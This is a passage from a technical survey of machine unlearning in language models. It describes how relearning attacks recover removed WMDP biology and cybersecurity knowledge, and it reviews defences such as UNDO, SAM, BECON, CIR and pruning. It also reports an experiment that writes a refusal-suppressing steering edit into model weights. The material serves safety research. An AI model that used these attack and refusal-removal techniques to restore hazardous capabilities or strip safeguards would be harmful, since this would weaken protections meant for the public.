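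The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts it had learned in pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions with overlapping ones removed. After unlearning, each run retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so the unlearning had to work in more than one format. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers, each at a strength that reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%.

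Each method's score was the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Every method scored at least 88%. Even when RMU was strong enough to lower accuracy on retained material to 25%, retraining restored high accuracy on the forgotten years.

The results differed for facts that the model had learned by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned Llama 3 on randomly generated names and birthdays, then used each method to make it unlearn them. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. They suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, as Jain and colleagues found. If so, tests that use invented facts make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

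The researchers also checked that the attack could find knowledge that was certainly present. They trained the birthdays into the first half of the layers until accuracy reached 98%, froze those layers, and unlearned using only the second half. Accuracy on the forget set dropped to 35%, and retraining on T brought it back to 83%. The attack might still miss knowledge if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network. The test also needs independent facts, so it is unsuitable for a skill such as coding.

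*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a possible exception to the 88% result. Its unlearned model was fine-tuned on two of five forgotten topics and tested with 60 questions on the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 steps of fine-tuning and 9 after 1,000. The sample is small and the score was still rising slowly, but the recovery is far smaller than any that Deeb and Roger saw for pretrained facts. Comparisons between methods also need a common starting point, so *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies Deeb and Roger's attack to versions of a model that had almost the same accuracy on the forget set before the attack.

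### Copying a model that never learned

The methods that Deeb and Roger tested only approximate the behavior of an oracle. A closer approximation might not have made the removal last, since Lee and colleagues' oracle-matched model quickly relearned the removed capability despite matching the oracle almost perfectly.

For that experiment, they trained small models from scratch so that they could also train a true oracle for each. The first model, with 100 million parameters, learned from a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and a billion of Korean. They wanted to remove the Korean, so they trained its oracle on only the English. The second, with 300 million parameters, learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division alongside English text. They wanted to remove multiplication and division, so they gave its oracle the same kind of training without those two operations.

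They then used distillation, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the probabilities that another model, the teacher, gives to every possible next token. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p(oracle) log[p(oracle) / p(student)],

which sums over the possible tokens and is zero when the two models agree exactly. For each oracle there were two students. One started from the weights of the full model, which had the unwanted capability, and the other started from random weights. Both trained on text that included the forget set, and the loss approached zero for both.

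Finally, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the oracle and both students on the forget set for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and took the most successful attack at each point. At every learning rate, the student with the old weights relearned much faster than the oracle, but the student with random weights didn't.

The oracle shows how fast a model learns the material when it really is new, a baseline that ordinary relearning tests lack. The result is a problem for designers of unlearning methods, because using any loss defined on a model's outputs means training toward behavior that the first student already had, and that behavior didn't protect the student from relearning.

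### Damaging the network and repairing it

Developers have no oracle to copy, but they can copy a conventionally unlearned model, which roughly imitates one. Lee and colleagues unlearned models with gradient difference, maximum entropy or RMU, then distilled each into a randomly initialized network. The new networks relearned the removed capability much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle. A student learns only from its teacher's outputs, which contain little trace of a well-suppressed capability.

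The quality of the student depends on the quality of the teacher. In the arithmetic test, RMU left its model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, compared with 80% and 1.3% for maximum entropy. The removal was also less durable in the RMU model's student. *DUET* (2026) reports a similar result for a teacher made with gradient ascent. The student inherited the damage to the teacher's general knowledge, and the unlearning was ineffective.

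Distilling into a random network means training a whole model again. UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) is a compromise that Lee and colleagues designed to save some of that work:

1. Unlearn the model with a standard method. The result is the teacher.
2. Copy the teacher and damage every weight in the copy.
3. Distill the teacher into the damaged copy until the copy works again.

The second step sets the copy's weights to

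θ(perturbed) = (1 − α)θ(suppressed) + αβN,

where θ(suppressed) is the teacher's weights and N is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new network. The mixing coefficient α runs from 0 to 1 and determines how much of the old weights survives, and β scales the noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the copy is a brand-new network.

Lee and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.8, stopping each repair when the copy had regained 95% of the teacher's performance on retained material or had used up one pass over the pretraining data. With a higher α, the model was slower to relearn but took more training to repair. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably, but for arithmetic α had to reach about 0.55. The amount of noise mattered less, and shrinking the weights without adding noise (β = 0) could also work. *Efficient Unlearning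 through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses a related step, repeatedly blending the current weights with freshly initialized ones.

At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute that retraining took. Filtering requires a developer to label all the pretraining data, while UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of it because its distillation step runs on unlabeled text.

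These results come from tiny models and capabilities that are easy to separate from what the developer wants to keep. Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, with the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions. They used α = 0.25 and β = 0 and attacked the model in seven ways, varying the training data, its format and its length, and in some cases shrinking and perturbing the weights before fine-tuning. UNDO made the model more resistant in both subjects, whether the unlearning method was maximum entropy or RMU. But it also lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 4.88%, and it no longer had the clear advantage it had in the small models, because other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general ability.

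Lee and colleagues attribute the problem to too little repair training. With α = 0.6, the small models had needed about 35% of their pretraining data (Korean) or 20% (arithmetic) to recover. Gemma-2-2B was repaired with 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion in its original training. That was not enough to repair heavier damage. MMLU accuracy, which was 55% in the original model, recovered to 49% with α = 0.25, 37% with α = 0.35 and only 25% with α = 0.6, no better than guessing. Their explanation is plausible, but they could not test it. If Gemma-2-2B also needed 35% of its pretraining data, a proper repair would take about 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what they used.

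### Moving far from the original weights

UNDO forces a model away from its old weights. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) examined whether distance from the original weights itself predicts durability. The study used image classifiers small enough to retrain without the forget set, which provided an exact reference for every comparison.

In their main experiment, Siddiqui and colleagues used unlearning methods to make a classifier forget 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. A model retrained without these pictures gets about half of them right, and several of the methods lowered the classifier's accuracy to about that level. The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned models on only the retained pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% for some methods, while the retrained model stayed near 50%.

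The methods that failed this way had hardly moved the weights, measured by the straight-line distance ‖θ(unlearned) − θ(original)‖. Another warning sign was that accuracy did not collapse when the weights of the original and a fragile unlearned model were blended in varying proportions, (1 − t)θ(original) + tθ(unlearned). It did collapse partway along the line between the original and the retrained model.

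Siddiqui and colleagues based three methods on these observations. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. Weight Dist Reg rewards distance from the original weights while it trains on the retain set. CBFT is meant to create a barrier by raising the loss at the midpoint between the two models. The first two methods were much more resistant to relearning than earlier methods. CBFT did create a barrier, but it moved the weights less and was less resistant to relearning, so distance predicted resistance better than the barrier did. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

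Weight Distortion and UNDO both damage the whole network and then repair it, and it's encouraging that this worked in two such different settings. But remembering 500 odd pictures is very different from knowing biology, and *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that distance alone doesn't predict how well a language model resists relearning. Results can also change with the data. When *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with a retrained oracle, all of them recovered less of the forgotten class than the oracle did on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces.

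The blending test also has limits, because resembling a retrained model on it evidently doesn't make unlearning last. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, used the test to compare unlearned language models with retrained ones. For most methods, a barrier separated the unlearned model from the retrained one, which suggests that these methods work by a different mechanism than retraining. NPO was the only exception, but its forgetting faded quickly in another of their tests, when they fine-tuned a model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

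### Settling where the loss is flat

A different strategy leaves the original weights mostly in place and tries to make the unlearning hard to reverse. Fine-tuning follows the slope of the loss. If a small step from the unlearned weights restores the capability, the loss surface is steep there, and a developer could look for weights where it is flatter.

Fan and colleagues do this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a technique that other researchers had developed to help models generalize. It trains the model against an imagined attacker who can shift the weights by a small amount δ:

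min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_f(θ + δ) ] + λL_r(θ).

L_f is low when the model has forgotten, L_r is the error on retained text, λ weighs the two, and ρ limits the size of the attacker's shift. To a first approximation, the worst shift is a step of length ρ straight up the gradient of L_f, and the forgetting term becomes

L_f(θ) + ρ‖∇L_f(θ)‖.

The model must therefore forget and reach weights where the gradient of the forgetting loss is small. The table shows Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions after attacks, so lower accuracy means more of the unlearning survived.

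| Fine-tuning on forget examples | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 examples, one pass | 43% | 30% |
| 20 examples, three passes | 63% | 41% |
| 40 examples, one pass | 61% | 50% |
| 60 examples, one pass | 63% | 55% |

SAM helped in every case but lowered the MMLU score from 44% to 42%. Its protection was also growing weak once an attack used 60 examples, which is a very small number.

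*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called BECON. During training, BECON takes a small trial step in the direction an attacker would take and penalizes the model in proportion to how much the step helps the attacker. The penalty is roughly ρ‖∇L_H‖, where L_H is the error on harmful data, so training pushes the model onto a plateau where L_H has almost no slope. BECON also makes the curvature more uneven, with some directions very steep and others very shallow. Gradient descent must then take steps small enough for the steep directions, so it makes little progress along the shallow ones. In a separate test against harmful fine-tuning, the plateau penalty accounted for most of the benefit.

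On Zephyr-7B with NPO alone, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions rose from 26% to 51% after three passes of relearning, and to 63% with 60 examples. With BECON added, accuracy was 26% after three passes and 36% with 60 examples. The NPO baseline did better after three passes here than in Fan and colleagues' experiments, so one can't conclude from these numbers that BECON beats SAM.

Longer training or a higher learning rate can weaken these defenses. Nguyen and colleagues used BECON to protect Llama 2 7B and then trained it on harmful instructions. The share of harmful responses was 1% after 5 passes, 27% after 20 and 52.5% after 100. Increasing the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00005 was enough to raise the share from 1% to 34%. They conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. Earlier studies found similar weaknesses in other methods. In Lee and colleagues'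 tests on small models, 500 steps of relearning removed much of the effect of SAM and of RepNoise, which adds noise to the activations for harmful text. UNDO kept more of its effect. Deeb and Roger also tested a RepNoise model. After an extensive search over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much capability from it as they could get by fine-tuning the original model.

Flatness can still be useful, since making an attacker work harder may be all a developer needs. But slow relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed. The digit generators relearned more slowly than an oracle that never had the knowledge, so missing knowledge can't explain all of their resistance.

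### A large footprint with a narrow scope

The most durable results so far come from rebuilding the whole network. Fan and colleagues saw a hint that broader changes last longer when they tested RMU, which updated only layers 5 to 7 of Zephyr-7B. RMU kept more general ability than NPO (57% on MMLU, against about 45% for the other methods) but resisted relearning less well than NPO with SAM. They suggest RMU was less resistant because an attacker can train the whole model, while RMU protects only part of it. The methods also differ in other ways, so the number of layers may not be the reason.

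Oracle matching could adjust every weight in the model, yet the old capability remained easy to recover, so changing many weights is not enough. In UNDO, how badly the old weights are damaged seems to matter more than how many of them change. After heavy damage, the network has to relearn much of what it can do from a teacher that no longer displays the unwanted capability.

A developer can remove one capability selectively even if the edit changes the whole network. UNDO damaged all of the arithmetic model's abilities, but the repair restored only addition and subtraction because the teacher performed only those two operations. A higher α makes the removal more durable but requires a longer repair. Without enough data and compute for that repair, the model loses some general ability, as Gemma-2-2B's MMLU scores showed.

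UNDO damages the whole network because it uses no information about where the unwanted capability is. If a developer could identify the weights or directions responsible for the capability, a much smaller change might remove as much of it. Neither the oracle experiment nor the UNDO results rule that out.

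## Removing a capability by targeting what is specific to it

Interpretability research offers ways to find which parts of a network a capability depends on. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) found that the location of an edit can greatly affect how well it resists relearning.

### Where a fact is looked up and where it is read out

Earlier research suggests that a language model recalls a fact in two stages. Feed-forward networks in the early and middle layers add information about a subject to the subject's activations, such as an athlete's sport to the activations for the athlete's name. Later attention heads and feed-forward networks pick out the attribute needed to answer the prompt and turn it into an answer. Guo and colleagues call these stages fact lookup and attribute extraction.

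To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers, or probes, to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. The probes' accuracy rose sharply over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 8B, so the researchers treated the feed-forward networks in those layers as the lookup stage. For comparison, they used causal tracing and attribution patching, a faster approximation of it. Both score a component by its effect on the final answer and tended to favor the extraction stage. The researchers trained the same number of weights with each method.

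The researchers then taught the models a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes by fine-tuning only the chosen components. They attacked these edits with Deeb and Roger's test, retraining the models on the correct sport for half the athletes and testing them on the other half. The attack recovered up to 63% of the original answers when causal tracing had chosen the components, and about 20% when the edit was in the lookup layers.

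Another experiment by Guo and colleagues suggests why. They made the models unlearn the sport of every basketball player. In the prompt format used for training, accuracy fell to almost zero whether they edited the components found by attribution patching or the lookup layers. In a multiple-choice format, accuracy was 76.7% after the attribution-patching edits and 11.0% after the lookup-layer edits. In the experiment with individual athletes, probes could still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly after edits to output-traced components. Editing the extraction stage apparently leaves the fact in the activations, so a different prompt or a little retraining can recover it.

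These results are stronger evidence that extraction is a bad place to edit than that lookup is the best one. Training every component cut accuracy on the multiple-choice basketball questions to 19.6%, nearly as low as training the lookup layers did, although it lowered MMLU slightly more (to 59.5%, against 61.3%). An appendix describes training every component, or even a random selection, as competitive with training the lookup layers in the relearning test. The relearning result also comes from only one task. Attacks on the basketball edits always succeeded, because a model that relearns the sport of half the players can guess the rest, and attacks on edited CounterFact facts never recovered more than 7%, wherever the edit was.

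The lookup result doesn't fit well with the idea that a more concentrated edit is more precise. Guo and colleagues describe the lookup components as more diffuse than the extraction components, and suggest that output tracing appears more precise because it picks the extraction components. By their account, the edit that lasted targeted the source of the fact, which was spread over several layers.

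Diffuse mechanisms may also be harder to edit. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, examined circuits, the sets of connections that a model relies on for particular predictions. Facts that were easy to unlearn had compact circuits in the earlier layers, while hard ones had more spread-out circuits closer to the output. Choosing the hardest facts by this measure lowered the average unlearning score from 57.8 to 43.7. The researchers didn't try to restore the facts afterward, so this is evidence about removal, not durability.

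### Filtering out what facts have in common

Even the right layer holds many facts, and an update aimed at one can change others. Sondej and Yang tried to prevent this with CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations). The 84% overlap they reported between the Paris and Madrid updates is a cosine similarity, which is 100% when two updates point in the same direction and zero when they are unrelated. It predicts spillover but doesn't measure how much the model forgot.

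The same comparison shows that an ordinary update can be too narrow as well as too broad. The update for "The capital of France is Paris" overlapped 54% with the update for the same fact in German, 16% in Russian and 4% in Portuguese. It would therefore do far more damage to an English sentence about Spain than to the targeted fact in Russian.

The overlap arises because training builds each update from the same kind of product that MEND modifies, here gaᵀ, where a is the vector of activations entering a weight matrix and g is the gradient at its output. Facts that share most of a and g share most of the update. Sondej and Yang first tried blocking the individual weights that an update to a third fact marked as disruptive. This left the disruption to other facts at 33% of the useful effect on rewordings of the target. Blocking whole rows and columns, which amounts to deleting entries of a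 and g, reduced it to 5%. But a single entry can help to encode several things, so CIR removes directions instead:

1. It runs the forget text through the model and records a and g for each feed-forward network it is training.
2. It computes the mean of the recorded activations and their principal components, which are the directions along which they vary most. It does the same for the gradients.
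3. It removes the mean direction and the leading components from every a and g. The researchers settled on 24 components for activations and 36 for gradients, but anything from 12 to 48 worked about equally well.
4. It multiplies what is left of g and a to get the update, and applies it.
5. It recomputes the components after each pass through the forget text, because they drift as the model changes.

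If m is the mean direction, scaled to length 1, and p₁ to pₖ are the principal components, the third step is

a′ = a − (a·m)m, then a(pure) = a′ − Σ(a′·pᵢ)pᵢ.

CIR treats whatever is common across the forget text as irrelevant to the individual facts. This is reasonable for facts because their specific content is rare. Sondej and Yang doubt it would work for tendencies such as deceptiveness or power-seeking, because the relevant representations may be common in all kinds of text.

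They tested CIR on Llama 3.1 8B with facts from the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions, using a loss that pushed the output of each feed-forward network away from its original direction. They compared CIR with gradient difference and Circuit Breakers, which also pushes activations away from their original directions. After 100 passes of Deeb and Roger's attack, CIR had reduced accuracy 80 times as much as the best competing method in biology and 30 times as much in cybersecurity.

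These multiples give little indication of the size of the benefit. Later work measured the original model's accuracy on nearly the same biology questions at 64%. Guessing scores 25%, so accuracy could fall only about 39 points before reaching chance. If CIR reduced accuracy by 80 times as much as the competitor did, the competitor must have reduced it by about half a point or less. With a reduction that small, a few different answers could double or halve the ratio.

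Sondej and Yang also stopped the methods at different points, ending CIR's training when the error on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1% but letting the competitors continue to 3%. When they tried stopping the competitors at 0.1%, accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point, even before an attack. The higher limit was meant to help the competitors, and it partly explains CIR's lead in general performance. But CIR's advantage in unlearning doesn't depend on the different limits, since the competitors had barely unlearned anything at 0.1%.

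The researchers found by trial and error that 0.1% was the highest limit at which their pattern held, so the limit needs testing on other models and data. One of their own checks does support it, because letting CIR continue to 1% reduced accuracy after the attack only slightly further.

### What relearning restores first

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, from May 2026, measured which directions relearning restores. The researchers computed the principal components of Llama 3.1 8B's activations on forget text and tracked the activations along each component through unlearning and relearning. Unlearning caused the largest changes along the few dominant components, which accounted for most of the variation, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. It reversed much less of the change along the minor components.

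The paper derives this pattern from a simplified model of training. The share of the change along component k that relearning reverses is approximately

1 − exp(−cσₖ²T),

where σₖ² is the variance along that component, T is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, an attacker needs 100 times as many steps to undo the same share of the change along the weaker one. The derivation treats the network as approximately linear near its starting weights and assumes that the attacker's text has the same dominant directions as the forget text. An attacker with unrelated text would not fit that assumption.

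Minor component unlearning (MCU) applies the idea by removing the mean and the leading components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. CIR removes them later, from the quantities that make up the weight update, so a developer can use both. The table gives accuracy on held-out WMDP questions after unlearning, and then after Deeb and Roger's attack. All the methods use Sondej and Yang's loss. Before unlearning, the model scored 57.6% in cybersecurity and 64.0% in biology.

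| Method | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, relearned | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| With MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| With CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| With CIR and SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% | 25.9% | 31.4% |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

CIR prevented most of the recovery in biology while leaving MMLU almost unchanged, at 64.8% against 65.1% for the original model. Without CIR, the same loss lowered MMLU to 58.7%, and nearly all the knowledge came back. Sondej and Yang's account predicts this pattern. But CIR left some cybersecurity knowledge recoverable, and relearning raised accuracy to 37.2%. Part of that rise may not be knowledge, because the unlearned model had scored worse than random guessing.

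Adding MCU to CIR reduced recovery further, even when the researchers compared versions with almost identical accuracy before the attack. In cybersecurity, their accuracy after relearning was 38.9% without MCU and 32.6% with it. MCU did little without CIR. When combined with CIR, SAM, which looks for flat regions of the loss, worked better than MCU in cybersecurity but worse in biology.

It seems to matter that the removed directions are the dominant ones. When the researchers removed the same number of random directions in cybersecurity, accuracy after relearning was 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone. Removing middle-ranking components gave 36.9%. The number of directions removed can also change the result. In biology, removing only two raised accuracy after relearning to 36.7%, which was worse than not using MCU, while removing between 4 and 32 kept it below 27%.

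The same paper also shows that an edit can become far more selective without becoming much more durable. With RMU as the unlearning loss, CIR raised MMLU after cybersecurity unlearning from 52.8% to 64.1%, almost the original level, but accuracy after relearning fell only from 54.6% to 50.5%. The biology results were similar. Sondej and Yang could reply that these runs raised the error on Wikipedia text by 0.6% to 1%, which is above their limit. Even so, sparing the model's general knowledge was clearly not enough to protect the edit, and the choice of loss made a large difference.

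### Which weights an edit changes

CIR and MCU select directions in the activations. *Distance Is Not Enough* (August 2026) instead examines whether the location of individual weights predicts durability better than the total distance they moved. It introduces the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG), a score that a developer can calculate without running an attack.

Each weight multiplies one input. Let xᶠ be the typical size of that input on forget text and xʳ its size on retained text. The importance of a weight w for each kind of text is

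F = |w|·xᶠ/xʳ and R = |w|·xʳ/xᶠ,

with a tiny constant added to the denominators to avoid dividing by zero. If D holds the squared change in every weight, then

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D).

The score is high if the edit changed the weights that matter mainly for the forget text and avoided those that matter mainly for the retained text. The reasoning is that fine-tuning on retained text can barely change a weight if that text rarely activates the weight's input.

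The researchers tested the FRAG score on TOFU, a set of invented author biographies that a model first learns by fine-tuning and then has to unlearn. They used Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, five unlearning methods and three sizes of forget set, producing 30 unlearned models. They then fine-tuned each model for one pass over forgotten and retained text together. They measured recovery as the rise in extraction strength, which is higher when a model needs less of an answer to complete the rest. FRAG had a rank correlation of −0.78 with recovery, where −1 would be perfect prediction, compared with −0.36 for weight distance. Without the models made by the paper's own unlearning method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

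The paper's detailed results suggest that FRAG predicts recovery better than distance does, but by much less than the reported correlations imply. Ranking the individual models by their published scores reproduces the correlations for distance, but gives FRAG a correlation of only about −0.6 with the paper's own method and −0.3 without it. Rounding in the published scores can't explain so large a gap.

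FRAG also cannot rank most ordinary methods. Gradient difference, NPO and RMU change nearly every weight, and their scores were all close to zero even though RMU's edits were much easier to reverse than NPO's. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. The score mainly distinguishes methods that prune selected weights from methods that train them all. It is quick to compute, though, taking 25 seconds for the smaller model, compared with about half an hour for the shortest attack.

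### Selective but not small

The paper's own method, forget-retain pruning (FRP), scores each weight by its importance for the forget text, minus a penalty for its importance to the retained text, plus a bonus for its size. It then sets the highest-scoring few percent in each row of a weight matrix to zero, usually 3% of the weights in the feed-forward networks.

On TOFU with the 1-billion-parameter model, FRP's average extraction strength after one pass of the combined attack was 0.104. This was close to the oracle, a model that had never seen the forget set, which reached 0.071 after the same training. NPO reached 0.331 and RMU reached 0.742.

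FRP also moves the weights a long way, so this result may not be due to selectivity. Its distance from the original model was about 111, compared with less than 1 for gradient difference, NPO and RMU. In the larger model, FRP again moved the weights more than a hundred times as far as the other methods. FRP could therefore support the view of Siddiqui and colleagues, who found that distance predicted resistance to relearning in image classifiers.

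Two controls suggest that distance isn't the whole explanation. In one, the researchers added random noise to the feed-forward networks of Qwen2.5-14B, moving the weights almost as far as FRP did. The model's accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, so moving the weights that far did not in itself remove the knowledge. The other control compared FRP with an older pruning method that deletes whole neurons. When both methods moved the weights almost the same distance, FRP's models recovered less than half as much, but they had also lost more general ability, which could explain some of the difference.

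Another comparison from the same results largely avoids that problem. Deleting 1.5% of the weights with FRP moved the model a distance of 89 and left its utility, a combined score on retained material, at 0.483. Deleting 5% with the older method moved the model 120 and left utility at 0.499. FRP moved the model less and did similar harm, yet its edit lasted better, with recovery of 0.079 compared with 0.144 for the older method. This is the clearest evidence in *Distance Is Not Enough* that the choice of weights matters in itself, although it comes from one small model and one forget set.

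FRP acts selectively, but its effects extend beyond the hazardous knowledge it targets. In Qwen2.5-14B, it lowered MMLU accuracy from 78.8% to 66.8%, while RMU lowered it only to 78.2%. FRP also removed only part of the hazardous knowledge, leaving cybersecurity accuracy at 42.9%. That part stayed removed after one pass of fine-tuning on retained text, when the FRP model's cybersecurity accuracy was 41.7%. The RMU model's accuracy recovered from 47.9% to 55.2% after the same fine-tuning.

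Developers can partly choose how much general ability to give up, since a smaller pruning budget does less damage but also removes less of the capability. When the researchers adjusted RMU and FRP to leave similar utility on TOFU, RMU's models recovered between 1.9 and 4.9 times as much as FRP's. FRP's advantage over RMU therefore does not come only from doing more damage.

Longer attacks still succeeded. On the largest TOFU forget set, extraction strength in FRP's model rose from 0.062 before the attack to 0.120 after one pass, 0.318 after five and 0.752 after ten. A model that had never learned the biographies reached only 0.365 after ten passes, so much of FRP's recovery must have come from what the pruning left behind. Results on TOFU may also overstate the method's durability, because Deeb and Roger found that facts learned by fine-tuning can be easier to remove permanently than facts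 from pretraining.

### Mechanisms that move

Any method that targets particular weights or layers depends on a map of the model made before training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a map stays accurate. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on several tasks and repeatedly extracted the circuit for each task. They measured how much a circuit had changed by adding up the changes in the causal effect of every connection.

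The circuits moved considerably, even for tasks the models had already mastered. Connections involving attention changed much more than those in feed-forward networks. Chen and colleagues link this to earlier findings that attention mainly handles skills, such as copying a pattern from earlier in the text, while feed-forward networks hold factual knowledge. On this view, skills tend to move during training while knowledge tends to stay in place.

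They then tried training only the 800 components that a circuit analysis had identified as important for arithmetic, and compared this with training 800 chosen at random. When the model also had to preserve another ability, both approaches did better than training the whole model. But choosing components by circuit analysis was not substantially better than choosing them at random, so most of the benefit probably came from training fewer components.

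The analysis was slightly more useful for unlearning when the target was knowledge. For WMDP biology, training the identified components gave a forgetting score of 73.6%, versus 71.6% for random components, and preserved slightly more of the other ability. For induction, the skill of continuing a repeated sequence, the scores were almost equal, at 95.5% and 95.2%. During ordinary unlearning, the attention part of the circuit moved 0.84 for biology and 1.25 for induction, while the feed-forward part moved 0.57 and 0.89.

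Chen and colleagues didn't try to reverse any of this unlearning, so any link to durability is an inference. If later training can move a skill to other components, an edit to the components that used to perform it may stop working. The lookup edits, CIR and FRP all succeeded on facts (athletes' sports, hazardous knowledge and invented biographies), so their success isn't evidence that edits to skills avoid this risk.

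A developer may be able to predict some of how a mechanism will move during fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on arithmetic without restrictions and extracted the resulting circuit. They then went back to the original model and trained only the components in that circuit. This improved accuracy on both arithmetic and the ability they wanted to preserve, but they first needed a full trial run to find out where the mechanism would move.

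## Steering a behavior along a direction inside the model

A method like CIR can isolate the rare content in facts, but a tendency such as giving short answers affects almost every response. Developers often change such tendencies by steering.

### Finding and applying a direction

To steer a model toward brevity, a developer collects prompts that invite long answers, such as "Explain the stock market", and adds an instruction to be brief to a copy of each. The developer runs both sets through the model and records the activations at each layer just before the answer begins. The direction for a layer is

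v = (mean activations with the instruction) − (mean activations without it), d = v/‖v‖.

Dividing by ‖v‖ gives d a length of 1. Both sets cover the same topics, so the topics mostly cancel out and d should mainly reflect the instruction.

The simplest way to steer is to add a fixed multiple of d to the activations h at a chosen layer while the model generates text:

h′ = h + αd.

Another way is to amplify whatever amount of d the activations already contain:

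h′ = h + a·d(dᵀh).

Here dᵀh is the amount of d in h. If d = (1, 0), h = (2, 3) and a = 0.5, then dᵀh = 2 and h′ = (3, 3). If h were (0, 3) instead, dᵀh would be 0 and h would not change. Amplification can therefore strengthen a tendency only where some of it is already present, whereas adding a fixed amount of d can introduce it.

Steering at run time doesn't change the weights, so developers who run the model on their own servers can adjust the strength for each request, stop steering if it causes problems, and calculate a new direction whenever they update the model. An old direction may only partly work on the updated model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that steering vectors trained to improve mathematics in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the base version only 28% of the gain from vectors trained on the base version itself. But anyone who downloads the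 weights gets the unsteered model, so a developer who releases weights has to build the change into them.

### Writing the direction into the weights

Amplification can go into the weights because it is linear. If a weight matrix W turns its input z into h = Wz, then

h′ = Wz + a·d(dᵀWz) = (W + a·ddᵀW)z.

The developer can therefore replace W with

W′ = W + a·ddᵀW

and get the same effect with no extra code. A fixed addition can't go into W, because it doesn't depend on z. The new matrix has the form W + uvᵀ, like a ROME edit, with u = ad and v = Wᵀd, but embedded steering usually changes many layers and alters behavior on all kinds of prompts.

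In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues tested whether such edits survive ordinary later training. They made two edits to each of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, one to amplify brevity and one to suppress refusals. Amplifying brevity equally at every layer with a = 1 produced degenerate text, so they chose a separate strength for each layer to shorten answers while changing the model's predictions on ordinary prompts as little as possible.

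They then trained the edited models in two ways, updating all the weights each time. For supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, they used 262,144 examples from a general dataset called OpenOrca. For reinforcement learning from human feedback, they trained for about 420 steps. They didn't choose either dataset to undo the edits.

To measure brevity, they asked each model 300 questions with an instruction to answer very briefly, and took the average length L in tokens. Their preservation score is

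P = (L_base − L_trained) / (L_base − L_edited),

where the three lengths come from the original model, the edited model after further training, and the edited model before it. For Qwen3-14B, the edit cut the average from 30.8 tokens to 17.1, and supervised fine-tuning raised it to 26.8. The score is (30.8 − 26.8) / (30.8 − 17.1) = 0.29, so 29% of the effect remained. For the other edit, they used the same formula with the share of 100 harmful requests that the model refused.

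| Model | Brevity, supervised | Brevity, reinforcement | Refusal edit, supervised | Refusal edit, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 95% | 38% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 118% | 109% | 47% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 122% | 102% | 56% | 101% |
| Qwen3 14B | 29% | 113% | 15% | 98% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | −3% | 96% | −4% | 89% |
| Mean | 73% | 103% | 31% | 98% |

After supervised fine-tuning, the three Llama models kept the whole brevity effect or more, and the other two models lost most or all of it. The models kept 73% of the effect on average, but no single model was close to that figure. Qwen3's loss was only about 10 tokens because its answers were short to begin with.

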